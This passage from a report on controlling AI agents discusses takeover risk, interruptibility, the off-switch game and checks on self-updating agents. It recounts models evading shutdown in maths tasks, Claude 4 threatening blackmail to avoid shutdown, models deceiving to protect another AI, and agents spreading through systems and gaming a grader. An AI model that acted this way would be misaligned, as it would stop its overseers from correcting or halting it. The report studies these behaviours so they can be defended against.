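Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate for the coming year. Over three years he put the risk near 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). A steady 10 per cent a year would add up to only 27 per cent over three years:

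1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 27 per cent

Together, the two estimates imply a risk of about 25 per cent in each of the second and third years. Christiano evidently expects the danger to grow quickly as models improve.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wanted companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

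Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as calling the field's course over the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". The July attack supports his concern, since hundreds of agents coordinated without permission and their developer was slow to notice. It gives much less support to his specific percentages, which are an expert's judgement because there is no record of past takeovers from which to calculate them.

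In remarks reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he also argued that such a system could keep people from stopping it by recruiting human allies or setting people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or the technology companies. The agent in AISI's test that invented people to influence a software maintainer did something similar on a tiny scale. It failed, but it faced one attentive person with a clear reason to be suspicious rather than a divided public.

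### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they dispute that a superintelligence would overcome everything that normally slows change, such as regulation and organisational habits. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

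They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, society can't depend on every developer making every model safe, or on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. They therefore recommend a range of defences centred on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Resilience is the ability of institutions to withstand failures and recover from them, whatever the cause. For example, a hospital that can work from offline records can keep treating patients during a cyberattack, whether a criminal or a runaway agent is responsible.

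Resilience limited the damage in two of the 2026 cases. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents a week before OpenAI understood what the agents had done, and a maintainer with no connection to AISI rejected the malicious code. Neither defence depended on knowing the agent's goals or whether its developer had aligned it.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. OpenAI's agents showed similarly poor judgement when they spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. Taking over a country would be an extremely open-ended task, so if agents' judgement on such tasks improves slowly, Christiano's dates are too early.

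But agents can practise hacking and improve quickly, because each attempt to break into a computer either works or it doesn't. Hacking can also harm people without a slow institution having to adopt it first. The institutional slowness that delays AI's effects can also delay the response to them. Hugging Face needed about two days to shut out agents that had taken less than 13 hours to spread through its systems.

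## Stopping and correcting a system that learns

Hugging Face could only lock out agents that belonged to someone else. The people who run an agent need more control than that. The agent has to respond to their reasons while it works, and somebody has to understand it well enough to answer for what it does. This is called meaningful human control, a term from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners wanted people, rather than algorithms, to remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Such control includes an off switch, which is of little use unless people can tell when to press it.

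### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns in use, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what it does. With ordinary machines, responsibility depends on control. The operating manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and is responsible for the result. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a person who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, unless the candle exploded, in which case its maker is.

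A manual can't describe behaviour that a machine hasn't learned yet. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator did nothing wrong, and the manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The manufacturer may even be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting times. But a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors along the way, and engineers can't prevent them all without stopping it from learning.

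Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap, because giving up such machines was unrealistic. He also did not expect supervision to close it, because some machines have better information than their operators or work too fast for them to follow. When an agent acts out of its maker's sight, the maker may not learn of a fault until much later.

This argument is weak where it moves from "nobody could have predicted this action" to "nobody is responsible for it". A company that sells a lift knowing it will sometimes strand people can be held responsible for choosing to sell it. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers.

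### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control.

They call the first condition tracking. The system's behaviour must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. Good results alone don't establish this. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, seemingly perfectly, but it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Checking for tracking therefore requires asking what the system would do if the relevant facts were different.

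The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for having decided to drink before driving. Similarly, someone who knowingly releases a system they can't predict may be responsible for what it later does, which answers part of Matthias's argument.

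A gap remains when some people understand a system and others are responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers and commanders who all act in good faith. The programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use to be the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action, so a fully autonomous system could meet both. A system with a human approver can fail both, for example if the approver presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Control also doesn't ensure that a system is used well. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because they are in control of it.

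### The invoice agent after six months

The invoice agent learned to pay regular suppliers promptly and, in June, paid a fraudster. Its January and June versions would pay the same invoices on most days, so the company's accounts look fine.

If a fraudster sent a request, the agent would have held the payment in January to check the new bank details, but in June it would send the money. The company required the check to prevent fraud, but the agent now responds to whether suppliers dislike waiting.

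Tracing has failed too, though the three people involved may all be conscientious. The developer understands the agent as it was in January and has never seen its notes. The clerk works with the June version every day but believes it still checks bank details. The finance director will have to answer for the loss but knows the least about the agent.

The company could make one person responsible for knowing the current version of the agent. This person would read its notes, regularly try the fraud case on a copy, and have the power to restrict what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar duty for pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks feasible. The job is realistic if the agent learns through a modest number of notes. It is much harder if the agent's weights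 change, because the person can then only test the agent. A monthly test of a model that updates every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, would cover about one version in 144.

Changing the agent's surroundings may be easier than understanding the agent. An automated car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on a road where cyclists have their own lane. The company could require suppliers to report new bank details through a channel the agent can't alter, and have a person confirm the details by telephone.

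### How an agent can learn to avoid interruption

When the responsible person does step in, the agent may also learn from the intervention. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor work matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it receives nothing. If walking to the door doesn't reduce the reward, an outdoor job is now worth 0.5 on average, less than a job indoors. The robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage outdoor work. If it could also disable the shutdown button, outdoor jobs would again be worth 1, and the same learning process would favour disabling it.

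Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and after every action they move that estimate a little towards a target:

Q-learning target = reward + discount × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + discount × value of the next action actually taken

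The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Setting it to 1 here keeps the arithmetic simple.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a brief takeover of the robot's choices, rather than as an event in its environment. Once outside, the robot can carry a box for a reward of 1 or stop for a reward of 0. Pressing the button forces it to stop. The table shows what each method then learns about going outside.

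| Method | Target when dry | Target when interrupted | Estimate in the long run | What the robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | Going outside |
| Sarsa | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Sorting indoors for 0.6 |
| Safe-Sarsa | 1 | 1 | 1 | Going outside |

Q-learning calculates its estimate from the best next action even when the person has forced a different one, so the interruption doesn't affect the estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, so it learns that going outside often ends badly. Orseau and Armstrong modified Sarsa to use an action the robot would have chosen for itself instead, and called this version Safe-Sarsa. They proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa both eventually behave as if nobody would ever interrupt them again. They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence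 doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

The proofs depend on conditions that would worry an operator. The robot has to keep trying every action in every situation, and if the button always worked in some situation, the robot could never find out what happens there. So in the proofs, a press of the button takes effect only with some probability, which rises towards certainty over time, and some early presses do nothing. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the proofs also assume that the robot can always get from any situation to any other, so they don't cover irreversible mistakes. And they assume that the designers chose the right reward.

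Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, without estimating values in this way, can easily be made safe. Cursor used such a method for its Tab model. The proofs also don't apply to an agent that learns through notes, because a note contains no target for a designer to correct. For example, if a clerk pauses the invoice agent whenever it sends a large batch of payments, the agent might write down that small batches go through without delay.

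Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting every interrupted session before the agent learns from it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the clerk pauses the agent only when she sees a risky shortcut going wrong. Without those sessions, the agent would learn only from the times when the shortcut worked.

An agent that is perfectly indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working, and might break it while tidying up some code.

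### The off-switch game

An agent with an incentive to keep its off switch would be better than an indifferent one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would have that incentive. In the paper's model, a robot aims to benefit a human but isn't certain what would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

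Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to her, switching off is worth 0, and she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time. If the robot believes that the action is good with probability p, then

value of acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

value of deferring = 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 0.5

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
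|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 60 per cent confident that an action is good, it gains a lot by waiting, because the human will probably stop the action if it is bad. At 99 per cent, it does better by going ahead, because she is more likely to block a good action by mistake than to catch a bad one. Waiting and going ahead are equally good at 95 per cent, which is how often she is right. In this example, the robot has a reason to defer only while its confidence is lower than her reliability, and it loses that reason as it learns and becomes more confident.

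If the human never made mistakes, deferring would be worth 10p. It would also never be worse than acting, because the human's choice would give the robot information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whatever the robot believes.

A robot that stops deferring when it is 99 per cent sure isn't necessarily wrong to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. The danger is overconfidence. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 80 per cent of the time, acting is actually worth 6 and deferring 7.5. The robot skips a check that would have helped, because it overestimates the value of acting without one.

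An agent that makes payments in an office could easily become overconfident. After 500 approvals in a row, it may be nearly certain that the clerk likes its payments, even if she looked at only a few of them. If she approves everything, the agent also gains nothing by deferring to her, so if asking takes any time, it does better not to ask.

### Objections and later work

Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between, which is very large for an agent that can write any code.

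Their model also covers only a single decision, and the robot can learn what the human wants only from her choice. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have a reason to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. A deployed agent has many such sources, including old emails, customer ratings and its own notes.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument applies only if the robot already aims at what is good for the human. If an agent aims only for a high score, the button is an obstacle, whatever pressing it might reveal about the human's wishes. Developers would have to train the right aim into the agent and preserve it through months of learning.

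*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model by setting the value of the action at random at the start, with odds that both players know. This makes the uncertainty easier to analyse, but it doesn't show how a designer could give a real agent the right odds.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it stays on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. He also argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so it should make an agent that cares about people more willing to stop.

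Thorstad argues against the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. His reply to that claim is strong, but it helps less with everyday mistakes. For example, the invoice agent may have learned that the clerk's pauses are usually false alarms, so a request from her would be weak evidence that anything is wrong.

Another approach is to train agents to favor neither short runs nor long ones. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its own shutdown. Their agents learned to choose about equally between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, such an agent averages 50.5, while an ordinary one learns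 to collect 100. That loss may be acceptable in a weapon or a power station, but few companies would accept it in a bookkeeping agent.

### Whether language models accept shutdown

Language models are built differently from the robots in these proofs, so researchers have tested them directly. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

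A prompt telling the models to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over all other instructions. Palisade Research, which did this work, reported in February 2026 that a language model controlling a robot also resisted shutdown, and that explicit instructions reduced but did not eliminate this resistance in simulated trials.

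Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a less alarming explanation: the models had conflicting orders to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and had not been told which took priority. Its stricter measure counted a model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 per cent of runs without advance instruction, and in 84 per cent when told beforehand to allow shutdown. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it, and o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each.

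All three models also accepted shutdown when the order came after they had finished their work. Google DeepMind therefore sees these results as a sign of accident risk, where unclear instructions cause unintended harm, rather than of a will to survive. In BlueDot's small replication, *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, o4-mini likewise resisted under the original prompts but complied in all 100 runs with the clearer ones.

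Commenters on the DeepMind study disagreed about what it showed. One argued that a model that blocks its shutdown to finish a task is reasoning just as people have long feared, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Developers can forbid specific harmful shortcuts in the prompt, but they can't list them all. Another replied that the goal of finishing this particular task explains all the data, without a general drive to survive.

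The second commenter's interpretation of this experiment is better. But operators have a problem under either interpretation, because real instructions are often unclear, and both sides accept that a model may then prioritise its task over an order to stop. Even 1,000 runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

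Other tests put models in fictional workplaces. In one that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which obeying an order would have shut down another AI. Some models disobeyed to protect it, and *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that they used deception to do so. The scenarios were invented and the models may have suspected it, but the results are a good reason not to make one AI system solely responsible for switching off another.

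A model's choice to keep running also reveals little about why it made that choice. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) examines whether adjusting a small model's internal activity as it runs can shift its answers towards accepting shutdown. The paper makes this point about its own test, in which the model only chose between "keep" and "stop".

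*ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses fake shutdown requests, a problem that earlier tests largely left out. An agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage, since anyone could hide such a message in a document it reads. The evaluation therefore lets agents verify a digital signature on the request. It also includes runs without this protection, in which the researchers plant fake requests in the agent's material. One reason agents gave for not complying was that their task took priority.

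This reason is especially worrying in an agent that learns. Zhao and colleagues found that the experience agents store is mostly about how to continue and finish a task. Months of work might therefore make an agent less likely to stop when someone tells it to. The maths experiments can't show whether this happens, because the models they tested had not been learning on the job. Developers could test this by giving the same shutdown order to an agent with six months of memory and to a fresh copy.

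### What it takes to stop a system in practice

A company shouldn't have to depend on the agent's consent. To stop it, somebody has to notice the problem in time, have the authority to act, and have a means of acting that the agent doesn't control. The damage done before the agent stops is roughly

harmful actions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to carry out the stop)

In 2026, detecting harmful activity by AI agents usually took longer than stopping it. The UK's AI Security Institute took about three days to detect its agents' harmful activity and at most an hour to end every run, so an instant off switch would have saved no more than an hour. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents' attack.

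Suppose the invoice agent starts sending one wrong payment an hour at 6 p.m. on a Friday. If the clerk notices at 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent will have sent about 62 wrong payments. A simple program that paused the agent after three payments to newly changed accounts could have stopped it on Friday evening. But such a program catches only the faults its designers thought of. It also needs a fixed standard to compare against, because if it treats last week's behaviour as normal, a slow change will never trigger it.

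Noticing a problem only helps if someone acts on it. After the June alert, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the hacking tests continue. People in that position tend to want proof, since stopping a large run is expensive and they may be wrong. But if stopping the invoice agent would cost 2,000 euros in delays, and letting a real fault continue would cost 100,000, it is worth stopping whenever the chance of a real fault is above 2 per cent. A company that wants its staff to act on such odds has to give someone the right to stop the agent without asking permission, and must not punish them for false alarms. The person already responsible for understanding the agent would be the natural choice.

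The mechanism for stopping the system should be outside the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, notes that an instruction, however firmly worded, remains "only another consideration the model weighs". But the model's output takes effect only through an ordinary program, so people can stop the system by revoking its credentials, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes.

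Operators can stop an agent by taking away what it needs only if the agent can't get it back. For example, the agents that took over OpenAI's internal software store would have controlled any off switch located there. The stop also has to reach every copy of the agent, and OpenAI at first overlooked one version of its research model.

Finally, the system needs a safe state to stop in. Cutting the power is fine for a warehouse robot standing still, but dangerous for a car on a motorway, which has to pull over first. Orseau and Armstrong's definition of an interruption allows for this because it lets a person make the agent follow any set of actions, such as stepping back from a cliff. They left planned interruptions as an open problem. An agent scheduled to be off for an hour every night should prepare for it, but an agent that has learned to ignore interruptions would have no incentive to.

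The invoice agent's shutdown procedure can be ordinary software that the agent cannot change. It would complete or cancel the payment in progress, start no new ones, and save the agent's notes and logs for investigators. OpenAI lost evidence of this kind, the agents' messages, when it rebuilt its software store. The procedure must also cover anything the agent has set up elsewhere. If the agent learned in April to save time by creating standing orders at the bank, the bank will keep making those payments after the agent stops.

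## Deciding which changes a system may make to itself

After stopping the invoice agent, the company has to decide what to do with the agent's notes. They contain useful lessons, such as which suppliers tend to send the same invoice twice, but also the lesson that led the agent to pay a fraudster. If the company deletes all the notes, it loses six months of learning, but if it keeps them all, it can expect another fraud. It needs a way to accept some changes and reject others, preferably before they take effect.

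### An update check, step by step

Software companies have long tested new versions of their programs before release, and researchers have adapted this practice for agents that change themselves. The agent first logs what happens during its work, but the log doesn't change its behaviour yet. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends logging the exact version of the model, prompt, tools and rules in use, along with every tool call, permission check and human intervention. The company has to protect these logs because they can leak private data.

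Next, a program working offline proposes one change, such as a note to pay regular suppliers without confirming their bank details. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, attaches a statement to each proposal identifying the part it would change, the records that prompted it, its intended effect and the version to restore if it fails. A reviewer who saw that the invoice agent's proposal rested on one complaint and one thank-you message might reject it immediately.

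The company then freezes the proposal and tests the changed agent on new skills, old skills and safety. *AgentDevel* (2026) counts the tasks an update fixes separately from those it breaks, because an average score can hide new failures. If an update corrects the agent's handling of 30 invoices out of 1,000 but causes errors on 20 others, the overall score rises by one percentage point, even if those 20 include every attempted fraud.

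*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets strict rules for this stage. Once anyone has used test results to adjust a proposed update, the adjusted version needs new test cases. An update must also pass every mandatory check, such as a limit on permissions, no matter how much it improves performance.

An update that passes first goes into limited use, which engineers call a canary release. The invoice agent might use its new note only for invoices under 100 euros for a week, while the old version handles the rest. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance which results would end the trial and preventing the agent from changing again during the trial. If the trial goes well, the update becomes permanent, but the company continues to monitor the agent and keeps the previous version for rollback.

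Test results should also have an expiry date. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes tying each result to the exact configuration tested, a review date and a list of the components it depends on. A major change to the model would then invalidate the results of a test of the model's refusals but not those of a test of the bank's payment limit, so the company wouldn't have to repeat every test. Nobody has tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges that its rules don't cover many small changes adding up, and advises companies to set a limit on the total.

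### How forty small losses add up

Suppose the invoice agent refuses 95 per cent of a set of harmful requests before release, and the company accepts any update that costs no more than 0.5 percentage points. If 40 updates each cost exactly that much, all of them pass, and the final refusal rate is

95 − 40 × 0.5 = 75 per cent

The company could instead compare each update with the original agent and allow a total loss of 2 points. The table shows the results of applying each rule to the same series of updates.

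| Update | Refusal rate (%) | Loss since previous version | Loss since original | Rule comparing with previous version | Rule comparing with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Accept | Accept |
| 4 | 93.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Accept | Accept |
| 5 | 92.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Accept | Reject |
| 40 | 75.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 | Accept | Reject |

Comparing with the original also makes the loss easier to see. If the company tests each version on 1,000 randomly chosen requests, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two versions by about one percentage point. A loss of half a point per update would be too small to distinguish from chance, so the developers could honestly report after each of 40 updates that nothing had significantly changed. A comparison with the original would clearly show the total loss of 20 points.

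Lonkar's scheme therefore requires an update to do the main task better than the current version, without being much worse than a fixed reference version at protected abilities. The invoice agent would have to pay invoices better than it did last week without becoming much worse than the January version at catching fraud.

At some point the company will want to replace the reference, perhaps because the old agent can't read a new invoice format. Lonkar proved that the total loss stays limited if each new reference has to pass a test against the previous one:

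largest total loss = loss allowed from current reference + sum of losses allowed at each replacement

If the company allows the agent to score up to 2 points below the current reference, and each new reference to score up to 1 point below the one it replaces, after three replacements the agent can be at most 5 points worse than the original. The guarantee has a small, preset chance of failing because it relies on samples. It holds only if the company keeps the same measure and the same mix of test tasks throughout, and it doesn't cover unmeasured abilities.

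A fixed reference can also preserve a mistake. If the January agent refused some legitimate requests because they resembled fraud, a limit on how many refusals an update may remove could block an update that corrects this. Someone then has to examine the refusals and decide whether losing them is an improvement.

### Where the check breaks down

An agent that proposes hundreds of updates can learn what its tests reward by seeing which updates pass. An update can also make the agent's answers more persuasive to the evaluator without making them better. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) criticises systems whose only evidence of safety is a grade they gave themselves.

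Lonkar simulated an evaluator that overrated proposed updates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of 3,000 runs contained ten updates, and about half of them lowered true performance by 0.10, so the evaluator scored harmful updates as improvements. A check that relied on these scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 runs. A second check first measured the evaluator's overrating against a trusted procedure, which in practice might mean human judges, and accepted no harmful updates.

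The second check needed many test cases, though. When each update had 5,000 test cases per measure, and another 5,000 for checking the evaluator, the check rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The simulation used random numbers with known averages, so it doesn't show how the method would work on a real agent.

Smaller margins require far more testing. Suppose an update is better than its limit by only half a percentage point, and the company wants to be nearly certain of accepting it. With two measures and an overall error limit of 5 per cent, Lonkar's planning formula requires about 6 million test cases per measure for the first update, and another 25 million to check the evaluator. The formula is cautious by design, and other statistical methods would need fewer cases. But a company that updates its agent every few hours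 could not run tests on anything like this scale.

Limited release can still miss a bad update. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) points out that the same change in the world that prompts an update may also corrupt it. For example, if fraudsters switch to small invoices and nobody notices, the agent may learn that small invoices rarely cause trouble. A week's trial on small invoices would then produce no complaints, and the company would release the update to everyone.

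Rollback reverses changes only to what the saved version contains. Suppose the invoice agent shares a memory with a purchasing agent, which has copied the note about not confirming bank details. The company restores the invoice agent's January files, but the next morning the agent reads the shared memory and relearns the same lesson. A complete rollback has to cover every copy of the note, any tools built from it and any weights trained on it. The company has to recover money that has left the account separately, for example by asking the bank to recall the payment. Lonkar advises companies to identify irreversible actions before release and control them more strictly.

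Restoring a robot to an earlier version is harder still. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) notes that a web service can send its users back to the old version, but a robot's operators must restore the old skill and then re-verify the state of its control policy. The old skill may no longer suit the robot if its surroundings have changed since it learned the skill.

### What a check cost in simulated robots

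Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured some of these drawbacks. Across four training runs on a simulated two-armed robot, they replaced 12 updates with versions they had damaged by adding random noise to the weights. One check tried the old and new versions 30 times each and accepted the new one if its average reward was within 10 per cent of the old one's.

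The check rejected all 12 updates that the researchers had damaged. They expected this because they had made the damage large enough to notice. It also rejected 22.5 per cent of the updates they had not damaged, ranging from none in two runs to half in another. Ordinary training can make a robot worse, so some of those updates may have been bad anyway, and the rate of mistaken rejections is unknown.

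In another set of runs, the researchers released every update and restored the previous version if performance fell more than 15 per cent below its recent level. This method caught 9 of the 12 damaged updates and missed all three in one run. It never reversed an update without cause, but by design it ignored any loss smaller than 15 per cent. Checking updates before release worked better in this experiment and also kept the damaged versions from being used.

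Both methods compared each update with recent versions, so slow decline could get past them. If ten updates in a row each cut performance by 10 per cent, all ten could pass the check before release, and the robot would have only about 35 per cent of its original performance:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

### Limiting what an update can reach

Designers can also restrict learning so that fewer dangerous updates are possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically retesting it if it exceeds the limit. Developers then have to choose how to measure drift. A small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour, and tracking the refusal rate would not reveal that a customer service agent had begun offering unjustified refunds.

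The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers could identify the internal features that produce refusals, they could check after every update that those features still worked. This could be faster than asking the model thousands of questions, and it might reveal damage before behaviour changed. But researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking such features through training.

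Developers can also separate the parts that learn from those that must stay fixed. Qin and colleagues' design keeps a robot's planner fixed and lets its skills change, so operators can trace a new fault to a skill. A language model has no obvious place for such a division, because its refusals depend on the same weights as everything else. Developers can confine its learning to notes, but notes can still make it behave worse, as happened with the coding agent. Separation is more dependable for limits that do not depend on the model's compliance, such as a payment cap enforced by the bank.

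Dividing a system into parts can also make it worse at its job. Qin and colleagues compared four skill modules that ran in turn on a timer with a single module that received the same total amount of training. Of the attempts that reached the goal position, the single module still held it at the end in 73 per cent, and the four modules in 2 per cent. The main fault was the timer, which switched modules whether or not the current one had finished.

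Readable memory stores an agent's lessons as text that people can inspect and delete. With repeated safety training, developers let the agent learn freely and then try to restore any safe behaviour it has lost.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on total drift | Catches slow losses that single comparisons miss | Covers only what developers measure | Mathematical proof and a simulation without real agents |
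| Fixed and learning parts | Keeps outside limits in place whatever the agent learns | Hard to apply inside a language model | Tests on simulated robots; no test of the Oxford proposal |
| Readable memory | Makes single lessons easy to find and delete | A readable note may have unexpected effects | Already in products, but experiments show that text memory can weaken safety |
| Repeated safety training | Works even when nobody can locate the harmful lesson | Costs computing power and may restore little | One small test, with partial recovery |

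A company could combine all four methods. For the invoice agent, payment caps and readable notes would be cheap and would prevent the most costly mistakes. A limit on drift would show whether the notes were slowly making the agent more prone to mistakes. If the agent's weights also changed, the company would depend much more on testing and retraining.

### What the tested remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for the damage they had measured. They told the coding agent with memory to treat its memories as references and to decide independently. In the optimised workflow, they prompted the step that chooses between answers to pay attention to safety. The table shows the results on requests for malicious code, in per cent.

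| System and measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusals | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The instructions restored about 28 per cent of the refusals lost through memory and 24 per cent of those lost through the workflow. A reminder about memory also cut inappropriate decisions, such as offering unrequested refunds, from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent of cases.

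Warning agents about outside tools produced a larger gain. When Shao and colleagues told them to assess a software project's safety before turning it into a tool, Qwen3-235B refused 69 per cent of malicious projects, up from 7.28 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 68.5 per cent, up from 2.7 per cent. Both still accepted nearly a third. The test contained only malicious projects, so it doesn't show whether the agents also began rejecting safe ones.

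Researchers gave a short round of safety training to a model that had trained itself on its own coding problems. The share of safe answers rose only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the model trained itself. A longer round might have recovered more, but would have used more compute.

Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning every tool an agent writes and having another model recheck it before each reuse, but they did not test this. They also did not test their deployment checklist as a whole. It includes a permanent log of changes, safety tests before each update, a rollback procedure that developers have tried, and human review of any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals.

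Auditing has done better in a related experiment. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that writes small programs to check whether another agent's actions are safe, then stores and combines them for later use. Although the programs were meant to improve safety, on average more than 20 per cent of the new ones had security flaws, and in one group of tasks half did.

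EVOLVE has a separate auditing agent that inspects the programs and sends faulty ones back for repair. Auditing cut the share of risky programs from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent in programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, and from 15.89 to 1.87 per cent in finance tasks with GPT-4o. Another language model checked the results for ten known types of flaw, so flaws that it missed or that fell outside those types would not have been counted. The experiment still suggests that a separate inspection is worthwhile, since even programs written for protection were often faulty.

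### Layered limits for robots

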